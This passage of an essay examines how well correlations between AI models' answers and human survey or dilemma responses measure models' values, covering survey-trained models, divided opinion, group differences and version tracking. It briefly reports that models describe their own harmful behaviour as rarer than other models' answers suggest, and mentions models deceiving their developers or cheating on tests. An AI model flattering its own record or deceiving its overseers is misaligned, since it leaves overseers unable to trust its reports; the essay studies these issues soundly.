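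Researchers can also train a model to match surveys, and *Distribution Shift Alignment Helps LLMs Simulate Survey Response Distributions* (2025) describes one method. The trained models gave much the same distribution when the researchers reworded the prompt, while models without this training changed their answers a great deal. A model trained to predict survey results can therefore easily pass the test of stability. Changing only the last layer worked about as well as retraining the whole model, and such a small change seems unlikely to have given the model a nation's values.

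Asking a model about itself doesn't solve the problem. Blandfort and Pawar repeated their questions about the exact test items, but asked about "capable AI agents in general" instead of the model itself. The answers predicted the model's behaviour slightly better, with a correlation of 0.28 instead of 0.24. Other models' answers about themselves predicted it better still, at 0.35. Models' answers about themselves seem to reflect mostly a general idea of how AI assistants behave, made somewhat more flattering. For harmful behaviours, models gave rates 0.15 lower, on a scale from 0 to 1, when the question was about themselves.

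A researcher could check whether a model's answers to an opinion survey express its own views or predict the public's by asking each question twice, once for the model's own answer and once for its estimate of the public's. If the two sets of answers are nearly identical, the correlation with the public's answers may only reflect good forecasting. If they often differ and the model's own answers still correlate with the public's, forecasting is a less likely explanation.

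Slama and colleagues think that the preferences they measured probably reflect associations learned in training, not goals that the models pursue. Such associations can still influence many people, because a user who asks where to donate will get advice that follows the model's ranking, whatever produced it. But the difference between associations and goals matters for predicting what a model will do in an unfamiliar situation, since a model can forecast public opinion well without having any reason to act on it.

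### Should one model reproduce a divided public?

If half the public favours a policy and half opposes it, a model that always supports the policy agrees with half the public, while a model that supports it in half its replies matches the public's overall distribution of answers.

Current models tend to favor one side of a dilemma. Taubenfeld and colleagues collected ten people's choices and 20 written replies from each model for each of 2,262 everyday dilemmas. Where people were evenly divided, more than 91% of a model's replies, on average, recommended the same action. When the researchers took one reply from each of ten models from different families, at least 83% agreed. A user who asks a second chatbot will therefore probably get the same recommendation.

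Ten people are a small sample, so some of the dilemmas were less evenly balanced than they looked. If 70% of the population favours one action, ten people will still split five to five about 10% of the time. Ten replies also tend to overstate agreement, because even when both actions are equally likely, the larger side will average 62%. Neither effect seems large enough to explain agreement of 83% or 91%.

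*The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (Russo, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) studied 1,618 moral dilemmas from a Reddit forum where users judge one another's behaviour. It compared the share of people who found the behaviour acceptable with the share of a model's replies that did. The gap was small when people agreed and grew to about 0.34 for OpenAI's models when people were almost evenly split.

For any model that takes sides, the gap between its answers and people's will grow somewhat as people agree less. A model that always gave the majority's verdict would have a gap of 0.05 when 95% of people agree, and 0.45 when 55% do. The reasons that models give are a better sign of narrowness. The ten values that the models mentioned most, led by autonomy and care, made up 82% of all the values in their explanations, compared with 35% for the top ten in people's explanations.

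The best argument for matching the public is that if millions of people consult the same few models, and those models' answers all favor one side of an open question, they push everyone toward that side. Russo and colleagues add that people are most likely to want moral advice in the cases where opinion is divided. They cut the average gap from 0.22 to 0.08 by giving models sets of values that people had cited on similar topics.

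Each user normally sees only one reply. If a model matches an even split among people by recommending each action half the time, two users with the same problem can get opposite advice, and neither learns that people disagree. Taubenfeld and colleagues use the comparison with people as a diagnostic. They do not argue that assistants should give advice this way, and they leave open what a model should do when people disagree.

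Russo and colleagues suggest that a single reply could set out several moral views. This may serve a user better than a verdict drawn at random, but a reply that explains both sides doesn't pick an option, so a researcher calculating r has to treat it as neutral or discard it. If a developer taught a model to answer every contested question this way, the model's correlation with the public could become undefined.

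A neutral answer can also be better than one that matches human opinion. GPT-4o's refusal to rank lives by nationality seems preferable to reproducing any population's ranking of foreigners. But neutrality is less helpful to someone who has to decide by tomorrow. The model could instead recommend the action with the best reasons for it, even if half the public disagrees. That risks giving one company's judgement influence over a huge number of people, but a split in public opinion doesn't prove that both sides have equally good arguments.

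A view held by a large majority can still be wrong. In the 1950s, most Americans disapproved of marriage between Black and white people. A model that matched public opinion perfectly at the time would have disapproved too, and any improvement in its views on the subject would have counted as a loss of alignment.

Models that depart from a majority aren't necessarily wiser, however. In one of the everyday dilemmas, someone who had not checked their savings or work schedule had five minutes left to book a cheap trip to Iceland. All ten people advised waiting, but Grok 4 advised booking it. In another, a manager who feared layoffs asked whether to admit this to an anxious team. Nine out of ten people advised hiding the fear, while Claude Sonnet 4 recommended admitting it. A sensible person could defend either answer. Even some of the leading models went against a strong human consensus in 15%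 to 20% of cases. Someone has to read these cases to find out which are mistakes, because all of them lower r.

The right target depends on how the model is used. A simulated survey should reproduce the public's distribution of answers, including its errors. An assistant has no ideal correlation with the public, so a higher one is not necessarily better.

### Whose answers, and to which questions?

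A model often can't match every group at once. In the eight Supreme Court cases examined earlier, Republicans' and Democrats' support for the rulings was uncorrelated, so a model with an r of 0.9 with Democrats could reach at most 0.44 with Republicans, and no model could exceed 0.71 with both. Someone has to make a value judgment about whether to favor one group or accept a moderate correlation with each.

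Group averages also hide differences between individuals. Xu and colleagues note that members of the same party often disagree. In the study of ten values, the models' choices correlated at 0.99 with the human average, but correlations between individual participants ranged from −0.79 to 0.98. A model can therefore match the average closely and still differ greatly from some participants. The human samples are often narrow too. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that their survey covers only American opinion, Huang and colleagues recruited only people born and living in the United States, and Russo and colleagues relied on the users of one forum.

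Agreement on one set of questions may not extend to another. Khan and colleagues had models play the role of people from 65 countries and answer a survey of six cultural dimensions, such as individualism and attitudes to uncertainty. They grouped the countries by the answers on all six dimensions, then tried to recover the same groups from fewer. With only one or two dimensions, the groups were close to random, both for the models' answers and for real survey data. A high r on abortion and gun control is therefore weak evidence about a model's views on a topic such as family duty.

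The correlation is even weaker evidence about a model's safety. Opinion surveys don't include questions about whether the respondent would cheat on a test of its own abilities or deceive the company that runs it. Many such questions have no human answer distribution to compare with, because people never face the situation. The dilemmas in *Mind the Gap* are closer to these questions. The paper started with 1,040 questions about risks from advanced AI and used a model to expand them into detailed scenarios. Its 16 values come from documents in which Anthropic and OpenAI describe how their models should behave. But it correlates each model's choices with that model's own stated values and involves no human respondents.

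Even with suitable questions, r would not measure how often a model misbehaves, because it does not depend on the average size of the values being compared. One model could lie ten times as often as another, and their rates of lying across questions could still be highly correlated.

### What the measure does support

A correlation between answers is still useful for claims about answers, such as comparisons between models. If every model gets the same questions in the same range of wordings, r shows which ones give similar patterns of answers. In the Reddit dilemmas, the profiles of ten models from American and Chinese companies correlated with one another at 0.99 or more. Whether or not the models have values in any deeper sense, this suggests that users gain little variety by choosing a model from another country.

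A developer can also track a model from one version to the next. If its correlation with older voters falls from 0.8 to 0.5 after an update, the developer can look at the questions where the model's answers changed most. The developer should test both versions with several prompts, since the new version might only be responding differently to the option labels. Kamal and colleagues found that models differ in which format changes affect them.

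A third use of the correlation is to find which groups a model resembles, provided that the researcher tests the difference between the correlations and reports the coding. Xu and colleagues' data are evidence that Llama 3 70B's support for 32 rulings tended to rise and fall with Democrats' support, but not that the model has Democratic values or would favour Democrats when summarising the news.

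Khan and colleagues recommend that researchers register their methods before collecting the answers, and that someone then try to overturn the result by changing the format. A model's resemblance to a group is much more convincing if it survives such an attempt.
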